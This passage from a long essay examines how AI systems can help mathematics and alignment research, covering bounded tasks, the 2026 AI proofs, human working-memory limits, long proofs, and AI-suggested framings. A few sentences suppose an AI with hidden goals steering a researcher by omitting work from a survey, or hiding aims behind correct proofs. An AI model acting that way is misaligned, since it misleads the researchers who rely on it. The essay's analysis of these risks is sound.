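| Calculation | A method that gives the right answer with the computing power available | At most, how its own computers will behave |
| Survey | The relevant work and a fair way to describe it | Few, though it needs facts about the world and some idea of what the reader needs |
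| Experimental design | A setup whose result will distinguish between hypotheses | How one part of the world will respond |
| Plan | Actions that reach a goal despite obstacles | How much of the world will respond, including people |

The boundaries are blurry. A sum that takes a second clearly belongs near the top, but a very large calculation can involve managing machines, money and time. In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops*, the physicist and science writer von Hippel (2026) describes challenging AI companies with a problem from his former field that he expected to be hard mainly because it needed so much computation. Anthropic's Claude solved it within about a month. The answer is a mathematical object that contains no plan, but an AI working at this scale may need more freedom to act than one proving a lemma.

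Surveys are the least certain entry. Yudkowsky treated help with literature reviews as safe but weak, and said that if it were enough to save the world, people should already be spending at least $50 million on it. A survey requires little search over outcomes, but an AI that had a goal could steer a researcher by leaving things out of the survey. Steering a researcher with a Lean proof would be much harder. Such hidden flaws are a separate problem from how much search the task requires.

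Experimental design covers a wide range of tasks. Shah's search for inputs that make a network misbehave only requires predicting what one program will do. Designing a protein goes further, because the result is a physical thing. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) describes earlier work in which Claude designed small proteins that attach tightly to a chosen target, using up to $10,000 of computing per target. This is fairly close to Yudkowsky's DNA example, except that the goal is narrow and a laboratory can test whether the protein attaches, though that test won't reveal everything else the protein might do.

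Large calculations, surveys and experiments confined to a small part of the world do seem to form a middle range. They can be very useful to a researcher without requiring the AI to work out how to steer events. But the table ranks tasks rather than AIs, and the same AI may be able to do all of them.

### What the proofs of 2026 add

Yudkowsky's exception depended on a shallow system that could do little except prove theorems, but the famous proofs of 2026 came from much more general models. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* credits the company's October results to an "internal frontier model" that OpenAI is working to release to scientists. A research version of Claude found the fast algorithm for the logic problem 3-SAT in Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). In November, the Associated Press (2026) reported that a mathematician at Anthropic said he had solved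 another famous problem with Claude's help.

This favours Yudkowsky's comparison with red and blue cars. Ngo could still be right that AI will excel at science before it excels at seeking power. But companies got these proofs from models that can also write programs, design experiments and make plans, not from a separate machine for mathematics.

One point in Ngo's favor is that these models have proved theorems far beyond what people had managed, and this has not by itself shown that they have goals of their own. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, examined OpenAI's release of results on 372 problems and noted that they took an average of only about three hours each of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. They concluded that this ruled out huge swarms of agents. A bounded run can evidently produce a very strong component.

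Other proofs took more search. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of setting agents to work on every open Millennium Prize problem, each a famous problem with a million-dollar prize. According to that account, the agents solved the one about fluid motion after roughly 88 hours. That is long enough to involve many choices about what to try next, and so a good deal of goal-directed search, but the goal was a proof that people had asked for.

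A correct proof is weak evidence about a model's goals, because a model could produce one with or without hidden aims. OpenAI didn't discuss the model's goals when it announced the October results, and according to Leech and colleagues, it published prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of them, so outsiders can see very little of the search behind the rest. The proofs also don't meet Karnofsky's test, since he asked for alignment research from systems that still seemed silly in important ways.

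They do support putting formal proof at the top of the table. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical implications of any of the October results, but expected people who understood the new ideas to find uses for them eventually. The theorems change little in the world merely by being true. Yudkowsky's exception offered so little hope for the same reason, since it needed aliens who would trade a superintelligence for a proof.

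A researcher can still give a general model one bounded task, such as proving lemma 1 in Lean. But this model is no longer the narrow prover that Yudkowsky was willing to make an exception for, so the researcher also has to consider what else it could do while it runs.

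## How much of a hard problem can one person hold?

If AI systems do only bounded tasks, the person has to do everything that connects those tasks. Ngo hopes that people could fill the gaps between less general AIs, but how much they can fill is limited by how many connections one person can keep track of. That number is tiny over a few seconds, but it can become very large over a career because people learn to pack a lot into a single idea, write things down and split problems up.

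### About four things at once

Working memory is the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller estimated that it holds seven items, give or take two. *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* recounts that Cowan later lowered the estimate to about four. Each item is a "chunk", a group of things the person already knows as a unit. The letters FBI are one chunk for most adults and three for a small child.

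People often seem to do better than this because they silently repeat what they want to remember. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* describes an experiment in which Chen and Cowan prevented this rehearsal. People then recalled about three chunks, whether each was a single word or a pair of words they had learned together.

The limit may apply more to the links between items than to the items themselves. In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) gave people lists of words and then tested them on one word picked at random. They made more mistakes with longer lists, but their wrong answers were nearly always other words from the same list. They still knew which words they had seen but had lost track of where each one went. This is a problem for an integrator, whose job is mostly about links.

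Splitting up a problem helps only if the parts can be understood separately. In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Halford and colleagues tested people on graphs of statistical interactions, where the effect of one variable depends on others. For example, a fertiliser might help only in wet soil and only for one variety of wheat. Nobody can understand this three-way interaction by looking at the variables one at a time. People were slower and less accurate with four variables than with three, and with five they did no better than guessing.

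A researcher with a whiteboard and a few hours can work with more than four facts, but still has to think about two facts at once to notice that they conflict.

### What chess masters see

In research first published in 1946, the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess masters considered no more moves than weaker players but were much better at thinking of the right ones. After seeing a position for five seconds, masters could also rebuild nearly all of it from memory, far more than weaker players could.

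Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the memory test with a master, a good club player and a beginner. Each player looked at a position for five seconds and tried to rebuild it on an empty board. In positions from the middle of real games, with 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly on the first try, the club player about eight and the beginner about four. Chase and Simon then scattered the pieces at random, and the master's advantage disappeared. All three players did worse than the beginner had on real positions.

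Chase and Simon thought the master remembered pieces in groups, since the master's memory was no better in general. When a player put down several pieces quickly and then paused for more than two seconds, they counted those pieces as one chunk. The master's first chunk averaged 3.8 pieces, against 2.4 for the beginner. More than three quarters of the master's chunks belonged to three familiar types, such as a chain of pawns or a castled king with its defenders.

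The researchers had expected everyone to recall about the same number of chunks, but the master recalled 7.7 on average and the beginner 5.3. The master may have linked some chunks together, or filled in pieces by knowing where they usually go. Later experiments on a computer screen mostly found that players recalled three chunks or fewer, though some of the masters' chunks were very large. Players in the earlier experiment moved real pieces, which may have broken up large chunks because a hand can hold only a few pieces at a time.

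Three players is a very small sample, and pooled results from later studies show that strong players do keep a small advantage on random boards. But the main finding, that experts hold more because each item is larger, has held up well.

Mathematical ideas work similarly. Uniform convergence is one chunk to an analyst, but a first-year student sees a distance, a number N that depends on the distance, and a condition that must hold for every later term at every point. Those three things nearly fill the student's working memory before the student starts on the five lemmas.

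### Counting the possible conflicts

The number of possible conflicts grows much faster than the number of components. Among n components, n(n − 1)/2 pairs could conflict, so 5 components have 10 possible pairwise conflicts and 20 have 190. Some conflicts appear only when three components are combined, and 20 components contain 1,140 possible groups of three.

Suppose a researcher checks every pair of components, and each pair has a 1 per cent chance of containing a conflict that the researcher misses. If these chances are independent, the researcher has about a 90 per cent chance of missing no conflicts among five components. With 20 components, this falls to about 15 per cent.

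Good definitions reduce the number of pairs to check. If the researcher divides the same 20 components into four groups of five, and each group affects the others only through one clearly stated result, there are 10 pairs to check inside each group and six pairs of groups, or 46 checks in all. The chance of a clean result rises to about 63 per cent. The researcher also never has to think about more than five things at a time, and can treat a finished group as one chunk.

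A shared definition can reduce the number of checks further. In the five-lemma proof, lemmas 1, 2 and 4 all depend on what "settles on" means, so a researcher can check each one against the definition instead of against the other two. If 20 components interact only through one definition, this takes 20 checks.

Grouping reduces the work only if the groups are separate. If a lemma in one group depends on a fact from inside another and nobody has noticed, pairs across the two groups need checking again, but nobody is looking for them. Changing a shared definition also means rechecking everything that uses it, as happened in the example. Much of the skill in integrating is therefore choosing where to divide a problem, which a person may only be able to do well after a few bad attempts.

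### The burden of knowledge

Chunks take time to acquire, and there are more to learn every year. The economist Benjamin Jones called this the "burden of knowledge". As a field grows, newcomers can study longer, learn a narrower part of it or work with people who know the rest.

In a 2009 paper, Jones found three trends in American patent data. Inventors' age at their first patent was rising by about 0.6 years per decade, their chance of switching fields between patents was falling by about 6 per cent per decade, and teams were growing by about 17 per cent per decade. In separate work on Nobel prizewinners and great inventors, Jones found that the typical age at a major achievement rose by about six years over the twentieth century.

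Email and expensive equipment could also explain some of this, since email makes it easier to work together and expensive equipment makes it more necessary. In *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?*, Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2013) used the collapse of the Soviet Union to separate these causes. The Soviet Union had been very strong in some areas of mathematics and had kept much of the work from the rest of the world. When it collapsed, mathematicians elsewhere suddenly had a lot more to learn, mainly in those areas.

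Agrawal and colleagues studied theoretical mathematics papers from 1970 to 2010, excluding any with Soviet authors. In areas where Soviet mathematicians had been strong, the average number of authors per paper rose from 1.34 before 1990 to 1.78 afterwards. In other areas it rose from 1.26 to 1.55. After adjusting for other differences, they estimated the extra increase at about 8 per cent. Mathematicians in the areas of Soviet strength also became more specialised and cited more Soviet work. The same pattern appeared in Japanese journals, although few Soviet mathematicians moved to Japan, so competition for jobs probably doesn't explain it.

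An 8 per cent effect is modest, and better communication probably explains a good part of the general rise in team size. Still, the effect is fairly strong evidence that having more to learn leads people to divide the work.

Age could make this worse if people reach the frontier just as they become less open to new ideas. The Jerusalem Post reported on a study in *Science* of 12.5 million researchers, which found that "disruptive" work becomes less likely as scientists get older. But the study measured disruption by how later papers cite a paper, and treated work that consolidates existing knowledge as the opposite of disruptive. An older scientist who is good at connecting ideas could easily score low, so the study gives little evidence about whether people get worse at integrating.

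AI should lighten part of the burden, because a researcher who needs one fact from a neighbouring field can now ask for it, with an explanation, and skip months of reading. But an explanation doesn't immediately become a chunk. Chase and Simon attributed chess masters' quick perception to years of constant practice.

### Proofs too long for one reader

Mathematics has several results that outgrew a single reader well before AI could produce them, and they did so in different ways.

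In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. They showed that every map must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries, and that none of these arrangements can appear in a smallest map needing five colours. Proving the second part took more than 1,000 hours of computing, and nobody could check it by hand.

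The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer-assisted proof of the four color theorem changed what mathematicians meant by a proof. A proof had been something a mathematician could survey, meaning read through and grasp as a whole. No one had surveyed this one, and mathematicians believed a crucial lemma because a computer had checked it, which made their belief partly experimental. Tymoczko accepted the theorem and concluded that the definition of proof had to be broadened to include this one.

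Tymoczko compared appealing to a computer in a proof to a story about Martian mathematicians with a brilliant colleague named Simon. Simon proves many theorems in the usual way, then starts to justify some results by saying only that he has checked them. The other Martians come to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer had the same form, although people know more about why computers are reliable than about why Simon is.

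Paul Teller, another philosopher, replied in 1980 that surveying is how people check whether something is a proof, not part of what makes it one. On this view, the computer only gave mathematicians a new way of checking. Teller's view looks stronger since Georges Gonthier finished a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in 2005, because trusting that proof mostly means trusting a small proof-checking program. But nobody can survey the formal proof either, and although it gives much better grounds for believing the theorem, it doesn't help anyone better understand why the theorem is true.

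William Thurston, a leading twentieth-century geometer, thought the controversy reflected "a continuing desire for human understanding" and had little to do with doubts about the proof (quoted in Ng, 2026, *On proof and progress in mathematics in the age of generative LLMs*).

The classification of finite simple groups has a different problem, which is its length. The theorem lists all of these groups, which are the building blocks of finite symmetries. People wrote the proof, and a specialist can follow any page of it, but it runs to something like 10,000 pages, spread over hundreds of papers by about 100 authors. Daniel Gorenstein came closest to being the integrator. He laid out a 16-step programme in 1972, tracked who was doing what, and announced in the early 1980s that the proof was complete.

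The proof was still incomplete because one large case, the "quasithin" groups, existed only as an unfinished manuscript. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap in 2004, in two volumes of more than 1,200 pages. Gorenstein's example shows that one person can direct a project too large to read, because a good plan let him work with 16 steps instead of 10,000 pages. It also shows that such a person can mistake a nearly finished step for a finished one, because the two look the same in the plan.

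Peter Scholze's Liquid Tensor Experiment went better, partly because software kept track of the details. Scholze and Dustin Clausen were rebuilding the foundations of the mathematics that combines algebra with limits. Scholze had spent much of 2019 obsessed with the proof of one essential theorem. He suspected that nobody else had dared to check the details, and he still had some doubts himself. In December 2020 he publicly asked people to formalise the proof.

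A group led by Johan Commelin did this in Lean. Within about six months they had checked the part that worried Scholze most, and they finished the whole theorem in July 2022. Scholze later said he could not keep all the objects in his "RAM" while looking for the proof, and thought readers would have the same trouble. Lean always displayed the current goal and what was available to reach it. Commelin could often see only one or two steps ahead, but that was enough to keep going.

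Formalising the proof also helped Scholze understand it better. The work took a good deal of convex geometry, which made him realise that the argument works by turning a non-convex problem about real numbers into a convex one about whole numbers. That idea is a new chunk, and it is much less to remember than the proof.

This is probably the best example of software extending how much of a problem one person can hold. But people wrote the formal proof, and Scholze learned from the questions they asked him. An AI that wrote it overnight would have removed the doubt but might have taught nobody anything. This matters more now that AI systems produce much longer formal proofs. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) describes one of the Riemann hypothesis that runs to about 17 million lines of Lean.

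### What good intentions can reach

A mathematician who doesn't understand a correct proof has lost something, but nobody is in danger. In AI safety, the same lack of understanding can be dangerous, and Yudkowsky explained why in a 2018 exchange with Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher.

Christiano wanted to build a powerful and trustworthy AI out of weaker ones. Roughly, he proposed training an AI to do what a well-meaning person could do in a short time, such as a day. Many copies would then work together, splitting hard questions into easier ones. A new AI would learn to imitate the whole group, and the process would repeat. In the version Yudkowsky had heard, the copies passed messages to each other and none of them had a picture of the whole.

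Yudkowsky objected that good parts don't necessarily make a good whole. He borrowed an example from the philosopher John Searle, in which a person who speaks no Chinese follows written rules for handling Chinese characters. The system as a whole may understand Chinese while the person inside doesn't, so the person can't use that understanding to order the food they like. Similarly, if a group understands something that none of its members do, the members' good intentions can't affect it.

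His test case was a technique for training neural networks called Hessian-free optimisation. Training adjusts a network's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce its errors. The simplest methods use the slope, which is how the error changes when each weight changes a little. Better methods also use the curvature, which is how the slope itself changes. The full description of the curvature is a table called the Hessian, which has an entry for every pair of weights, so a network with a million weights would need a trillion entries. Hessian-free methods calculate only the table's effect on one chosen direction at a time, which takes much less computation than building the whole table.

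Yudkowsky asked Christiano to imagine copies of an agent that each run for at most a day, start out knowing arithmetic, and are bright enough to learn algebra by evening. He asked how they could ever invent Hessian-free optimisation. Someone can explain a second derivative by comparing it to acceleration, but Yudkowsky knew no everyday comparison that would let a person without calculus use Hessian-free optimisation in a design. He thought the agents could succeed only by blindly carrying out the steps of a larger program, which would do the thinking, and that they couldn't tell whether it was using the technique for good or for harm.

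Christiano agreed that well-meaning agents can carry out a harmful search without knowing it, but he had never argued that a system is safe just because its parts are. He thought harmful behaviour came from particular pressures in training, and hoped to combine the agents in ways that made them more capable without adding those pressures. He and Yudkowsky still disagreed about how far thinking can be broken into pieces. Christiano wanted to settle this by finding simple tasks on which they expected different results and running the experiment. They couldn't use the example of inventing a new algorithm, because that was far beyond the machine learning of 2018.

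A human integrator partly answers Yudkowsky, because someone sees the whole and has years to learn calculus. But the point about good intentions applies to the integrator too. Someone who puts together a new training method without understanding curvature can sincerely want it to be safe, and that won't change the curvature's effects.

Chunking makes the problem harder to notice. A chunk is useful because a person can think with it while ignoring its contents. A chess master can safely do this with a pawn chain after seeing thousands of them. A researcher who adopts a ready-made concept from an AI learns the label without that experience, and may feel just as confident.

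The integrator needs to understand only what could change the result or do harm. In mathematics, that is often a short list. A researcher can use a machine's proof of lemma 3 without reading it, because the other lemmas depend only on what lemma 3 states. The list is much longer for an AI system that will act in the world.

### Does the ability survive delegation?

An integrator who hands over the detailed work may slowly lose the knowledge needed to integrate it. Thurston's career gives a reason to worry about this even without AI. In his 1994 essay on proof and progress, he described proving a series of strong theorems in the 1970s about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers. Within a few years most people had left the field. Thurston thought they left because his papers were too hard to get into and they saw little credit left to earn, not because he had used up the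 good problems. In his next area he spent much more effort explaining how he thought and proved fewer theorems himself, but many more people could work there.

Thurston concluded that the purpose of mathematics is to help people understand and think about it. Answers alone don't do this. In a passage that Ng quotes, Thurston describes beginners who print out the first 10,000 primes and discover that they didn't really want the list. Akshay Venkatesh, who won the Fields Medal in 2018, has a related worry that automation will make mathematicians lose their direct experience of the subject.

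Some controlled studies have measured how help from AI affects learning. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey different kinds of help while they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than a control group with only books and notes, but 17 per cent worse than that group on a later exam without AI. A third group used a version that gave hints written with teachers instead of the answer. Those students did 127 per cent better than the control group in practice and about as well on the exam.

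Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found something similar with adults in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to complete tasks with a software library they had never used. Half could use an AI assistant. The AI group didn't finish the tasks significantly faster, and they averaged 50 per cent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 per cent for the other group. The gap was largest on questions about finding and fixing errors, the skill closest to repairing a proof when a lemma fails.

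Scores seemed to depend a lot on how people used the assistant. Those who asked it to explain things generally scored 65 per cent or more, while those who let it write the code scored below 40. The groups were small, and because people chose their own approach, the higher scores may partly reflect the kind of person who asks for explanations.

Skilled people may also get worse at a task once AI starts helping them with it. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent before the clinics introduced it and 22.4 per cent afterwards. This wasn't a randomised trial, and other things may have changed over the same months.

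None of these studies tested integration. They measured how well people did school mathematics, worked with a programming library and spotted growths on a screen, mostly over short periods. A researcher might get worse at calculating and still be good at seeing how parts fit, just as people who use calculators can be good at physics. But the results are consistent with the chess experiments. If large chunks come from practice, people who skip the practice will probably have fewer of them.

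### Training the next integrators

Established researchers learned their subject before AI could do it for them, but it is less clear where their successors will come from. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs in September and early October. Of those who answered the question, 69.9 per cent said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. The survey spread by email and word of mouth, and its designers call it an informal temperature check, so the exact figure matters less than the direction. If early-career mathematicians do leave, fewer people could later keep the whole of a hard problem in mind.

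The written answers suggest that those who stay may also learn differently. One respondent now spends less time on details and more on "how the smaller pieces fit together", which sounds like ideal practice for an integrator. Another gets stuck less often because AI keeps supplying suggestions, but has missed some obvious observations that weren't among them. This person finds it hard to keep looking for another idea when there are already five to choose from.

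A third respondent compared an AI's proof to a bridge between two mountains. You can walk across and be sure that every plank is solid, but you have never touched the rock in the valley and don't know why the bridge had to be there. Before AI, they added, you could at least find somebody who had walked through the valley and ask them.

The most practical comment was a suggestion to give students small projects even when an AI could do them. The respondent's first paper came from a simple but tedious calculation that an older student needed, and it led to years of mentoring. Today a human integrator could delegate that calculation to an AI, and would want to, but doing it was how the respondent started to become an integrator.

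The drawback is that a student is slower than a machine, and other groups won't wait. Several respondents said they felt pushed to use AI more than they wanted because their competitors were using it. In *Let us not become strangers to Mathematics* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Arpan Sadhukhan argues for changing the incentives soon, because rebuilding a community that understands a field would be much harder than supporting one that still exists.

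In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) propose that universities rely less on papers and more on talks, oral exams and long discussions when they hire and train people. A paper no longer proves much about what its author understands. In conversation, an examiner can change one assumption and ask what breaks, and a student who has only read the proof will usually struggle to answer.

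## If an AI proposes the framing, who is integrating?

Researchers most need to know what changing an assumption will break when an AI suggests the change. A new framing only one sentence long can change the purpose of every other part of the problem.

### Four steps

Reframing a problem takes four steps: noticing that the current concepts fail, generating alternatives, recognising the right one, and reworking the problem with it. In the five-lemma proof, someone has to see that the definition of "settles on" is causing the trouble, think of other definitions, choose uniform convergence, and prove lemma 1 again.

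An AI can do a lot of the noticing, since it can list every result that doesn't fit, but that leaves the person with the harder job of deciding whether the concepts or the assumed facts are wrong. When nineteenth-century astronomers found Uranus straying from its predicted path, they kept Newton's law of gravity, inferred an unseen planet and found Neptune. Mercury's orbit was slightly off too, so they inferred another planet, named it Vulcan and never found it. The reasoning was much the same both times, but Newton's law was at fault only in the second case.

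If the AI generates the alternatives, the person loses very little. It doesn't matter who thought of uniform convergence as long as the person can see why it works.

Recognizing a good framing is harder to delegate. A researcher who lets the AI rank the framings and takes the top one doesn't know why the others ranked lower, so they won't know to go back to one of them when something changes. Their role is then close to that of someone who only approves finished work.

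An AI can do most of the work of rebuilding a problem within a framing. But people learn what a framing commits them to by working in it, and they often can't tell that it is good until they have rebuilt part of the problem themselves. If they hand all the rebuilding to an AI, they may lose some of their ability to recognise a good framing.

### Einstein and a list of a hundred ideas

Newton's physics has two kinds of mass. One measures how hard an object is to push, and the other measures how strongly gravity pulls on it. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, recounts that Newton found them equal to within one part in a thousand, and that Eötvös eventually confirmed this to about one part in a billion. Newton's theory doesn't explain why they should be equal.

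In 1907 Einstein suggested a reason. A person in a sealed lift can't tell whether the lift is standing on Earth or accelerating through empty space, because everything inside behaves the same way in both cases. If gravity and acceleration are equivalent in this way, the two masses have to be equal. Light crossing the accelerating lift would also seem to curve, so gravity should bend light.

An AI in 1907 might have given a physicist a hundred ideas for improving the theory of gravity, including Einstein's idea of treating gravity and acceleration as the same thing. The list would also have included Vulcan and the astronomer Asaph Hall's 1894 proposal that gravity weakens with distance very slightly faster than Newton's law says. Hall's proposal fitted Mercury's orbit perfectly because he had chosen the exponent to fit it, though better calculations of the Moon's orbit later counted against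 it. Einstein's idea did not yet explain anything about Mercury, so a physicist who ranked the list by fit to the data would have put it near the bottom.

Einstein published the idea that year, but few physicists took it up. Einstein needed help to develop it. In 1912 his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, pointed him to the geometry of curved spaces, which mathematicians had already worked out. An AI could easily do what Grossmann did.

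But even with the right geometry, Einstein still had to choose the equations. In a notebook from 1912 and 1913, he wrote down equations very close to the final ones and rejected them, partly because he thought they wouldn't reduce to Newton's law where gravity is weak. He returned to them only about three years later, in late 1915, when his new theory accounted for Mercury's orbit.

So the suggestion alone would not have been enough for most physicists. It might have helped someone who already thought the equality of the two masses was suspicious, but that person would still have had years of work left.

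### The 1911 test

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis suggested a test based on this history. It would involve training an AI only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, Einstein's finished theory of gravity. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) describes the proposal and several attempts at similar tests.

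By 1911 Einstein had published the equivalence idea twice, so a system that had read all the physics of the time would not need to invent the framing. The test would measure whether the system could pick that idea out from everything else in the literature and rebuild physics around it, which is where Einstein spent most of his time.

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on text from before 1900, then gave it observations that physicists of the time could have made, along with the lift thought experiment. The model occasionally produced an interesting idea, such as light breaking up into many independent pulses, which is close to the modern idea of light as particles. But even though Hla had supplied the framing, the model didn't develop such ideas any further, and it mostly failed, often by imitating the language of old physics texts.

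Making these models is difficult. Nick Levine and colleagues tried to stop their model's knowledge at 1930, but according to 张, some historical documents have wrong dates, and the model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out that telling a modern model to ignore later knowledge isn't reliable either. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, takes the easier approach of turning famous discoveries into puzzles that leave out the field's own terms, though a model that has read about a discovery could still recognize it.

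The historical models are also small. Talkie, one of the largest, has 13 billion weights, compared with 175 billion for GPT-3 in 2020. TypewriterLM, the one closest to Hassabis's date, has about 7 billion (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026, *A Language Model from 1913*). Too little text survives from before 1911 to train anything like a current frontier model in the usual way. The failures so far are therefore weak evidence about what stronger models could do.

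Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects the limit to remain for language models of any size. He thinks a modern model could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's premises but could not come up with the premises, because so little data pointed to them. Models can choose the best explanation from known candidates, as a doctor matches symptoms to a disease, he says, according to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions but world models might*. But he thinks they can't invent a cause that nobody has put into words. If he is right, the person has to generate the most radical framings, and the AI is more useful for the work that follows.

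### Is recognising easier than inventing?

People who ask an AI for framings hope they can recognise a good one even if they could never have thought of it, and often they can. Checking a crossword answer can take a second even when finding it took an hour. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested models on English-language texts from 1831 to 1930 and found that the models also had more difficulty writing a convincing answer than judging one. Reasoning models could usually identify their own answers as weak.

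A crossword answer is easy to check because everyone agrees on the clue and the crossing letters it has to fit. A new framing may change what counts as fitting. Einstein, for example, rejected his nearly correct equations because they failed a check that he later understood differently.

People may also recognise good framings through convictions they can't fully justify. In the newsletter The Ruffian, Ian Leslie cites Michael Faraday, whose religious belief in an orderly creation led him to expect an underlying unity between separate forces. Einstein's belief that the universe is a unified whole worked in a similar way. Someone without such a conviction could read the same list of framings and have no reason to choose the right one. But similar convictions have also led many scientists to the wrong framing, and historians write less about those scientists.

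An experiment by Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang shows that experts can misjudge ideas on paper. In their earlier study, language researchers rated an AI's research proposals as more novel than those of other experts, with average scores of 5.64 and 4.84 out of 10. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), they randomly assigned proposals of both kinds to 43 researchers, who each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out. Reviewers then judged the results without knowing where the ideas came from. Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas on every measure, including novelty, and the AI's lead disappeared.

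The model dated from 2024, so the result is weak evidence of how good AI ideas are now. The finding about the reviewers is more lasting, because even experts in the field needed to see the work done before they could tell which ideas were good.

This suggests treating recognition as something a person does by trying out a framing. AI can make that take much less work. A researcher could ask for ten framings, have an AI rebuild a small part of the problem in each, and compare the results. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith hopes for something similar on a larger scale. He wants AI to do much of the research that experiments and formal methods can check, and people to then use the results to help automate the conceptual research safely. Trying out framings works less well for one like Einstein's, which took eight years to produce its best evidence.

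### Are ideas what researchers lack?

John Wentworth, who does theoretical research on AI alignment, argued in 2023 that AI tools could in principle speed up that research a good deal, but that most people who planned to build them lacked the experience to see what was holding it up. He expected them to offer, for example, a language model that produces random ideas, which he said the field already had plenty of.

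Wentworth's reason is that a good idea has to meet many requirements at once. If a solution must satisfy 20 independent requirements and a random idea has a 50% chance of satisfying each, only about one idea in a million will satisfy them all, so a list of a hundred would almost never contain one. He thought the scarce thing was understanding the requirements. He would rather have a new researcher who understood them, with or without a new approach, than one who didn't.

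He thought tools for the other steps were somewhat useful, but mostly didn't speed up the slow parts. Writing the code for an experiment took him hours or days, but working out which experiment would be useful took weeks or months. A theorem prover could show that a definition didn't allow the proof he wanted, but not how close the definition was to working. Somebody could train a model on good definitions, but whoever chose the examples would need to know what a good definition looks like.

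Wentworth therefore advised people to do the research themselves before building tools for it. He compared those who don't to founders who sell laboratory tools to biologists without ever having worked in a laboratory, and guessed that skipping this step would cut their chance of making something really useful by a factor of ten. One commenter thought 30 to 80 per cent was more realistic and noted that some of the best research tools, such as Google Scholar, are general. Neither had much data. Wentworth's first choice was a tool that displays what strong researchers keep track of in their heads, such as an example to test each step against or the constraints that matter most. Such a tool would help a person recognise a good framing without needing to generate any itself.

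Some commenters defended the random ideas. One argued that people tend to keep thinking in the direction they are already going, and that a model's half-relevant suggestions could help them change direction more sharply. Because the person would still do the thinking, the suggestions could help even if nearly all of them were wrong. Janus gives an example in *Language Ex Machina*. Text from a model introduced an analogy between sampling from GPT and quantum physics, and working with that text helped janus form ideas for later essays. The same commenter also warned that someone who takes such suggestions too seriously might drift towards whatever sounds sensible.

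A different reply was that the right framing often already exists in another field. Researchers on one alignment theory worked out a good deal of mathematics before learning that part of it was already known in the study of imprecise probabilities. A tool that pointed them there would have saved them a lot of work.

Wentworth's argument is weaker now than it was in 2023, because current models don't produce random ideas. They can draw on most of the literature and discard suggestions that break any requirement a researcher writes down. But in a young field, researchers haven't written down all the requirements, and a model can easily produce a hundred suggestions that meet the written ones but fail the unwritten ones.

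### Who chose the options?

*Cyborgism* claims that "the human is the only one steering" when a person works with a base model through Loom. A commenter who liked the approach replied that this is false unless qualified, because steering also happens inside the model. Before the person sees any options, the model has already made some continuations likely and others very unlikely.

Suppose a model produces a certain framing once in every 20 suggestions. A list of 100 independent suggestions will then include it more than 99 per cent of the time. If a change in training makes the model produce it only once in every 1,000 suggestions, the list will include it about 10 per cent of the time. The researcher sees 100 suggestions in both cases and cannot tell when the framing is missing.

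A person using Loom at least makes hundreds of choices in a row, while somebody who picks one framing from a list makes a single choice and leaves everything else about the framing to the model. The model's ordinary habits are enough to narrow the work, even without a hidden goal. In their earlier study, Si and colleagues had a model generate 4,000 research ideas on a topic and found only about 200 that weren't near-duplicates.

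The same narrowing occurs when people use AI to brainstorm. *ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming* (Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch, 2025) reanalysed earlier experiments in which people came up with ideas with or without ChatGPT. In one, people had to invent a toy that used a brick and a fan. Among those using ChatGPT, 94 per cent of the ideas overlapped with somebody else's, and nine people separately chose the name "Build-a-Breeze Castle". The people working without ChatGPT all came up with different ideas.

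In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Qianyue Hao and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers and found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but that AI use was associated with a 4.6 per cent smaller range of topics across science as a whole. The study was observational, and much of the AI in those papers analysed data rather than suggesting ideas. The range may have narrowed because scientists moved towards topics that already had plenty of data.

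None of these studies gave researchers a framing from an AI and measured how hard it was to abandon. The closest evidence is the young mathematician mentioned earlier, who struggled to look for another idea after an AI had supplied five. The brainstorming results are still a good reason to write down one's own framings before asking an AI for any, and to ask more than one model. Using several models helps less if their developers trained them on much the same text.

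### A construction nobody would have suggested

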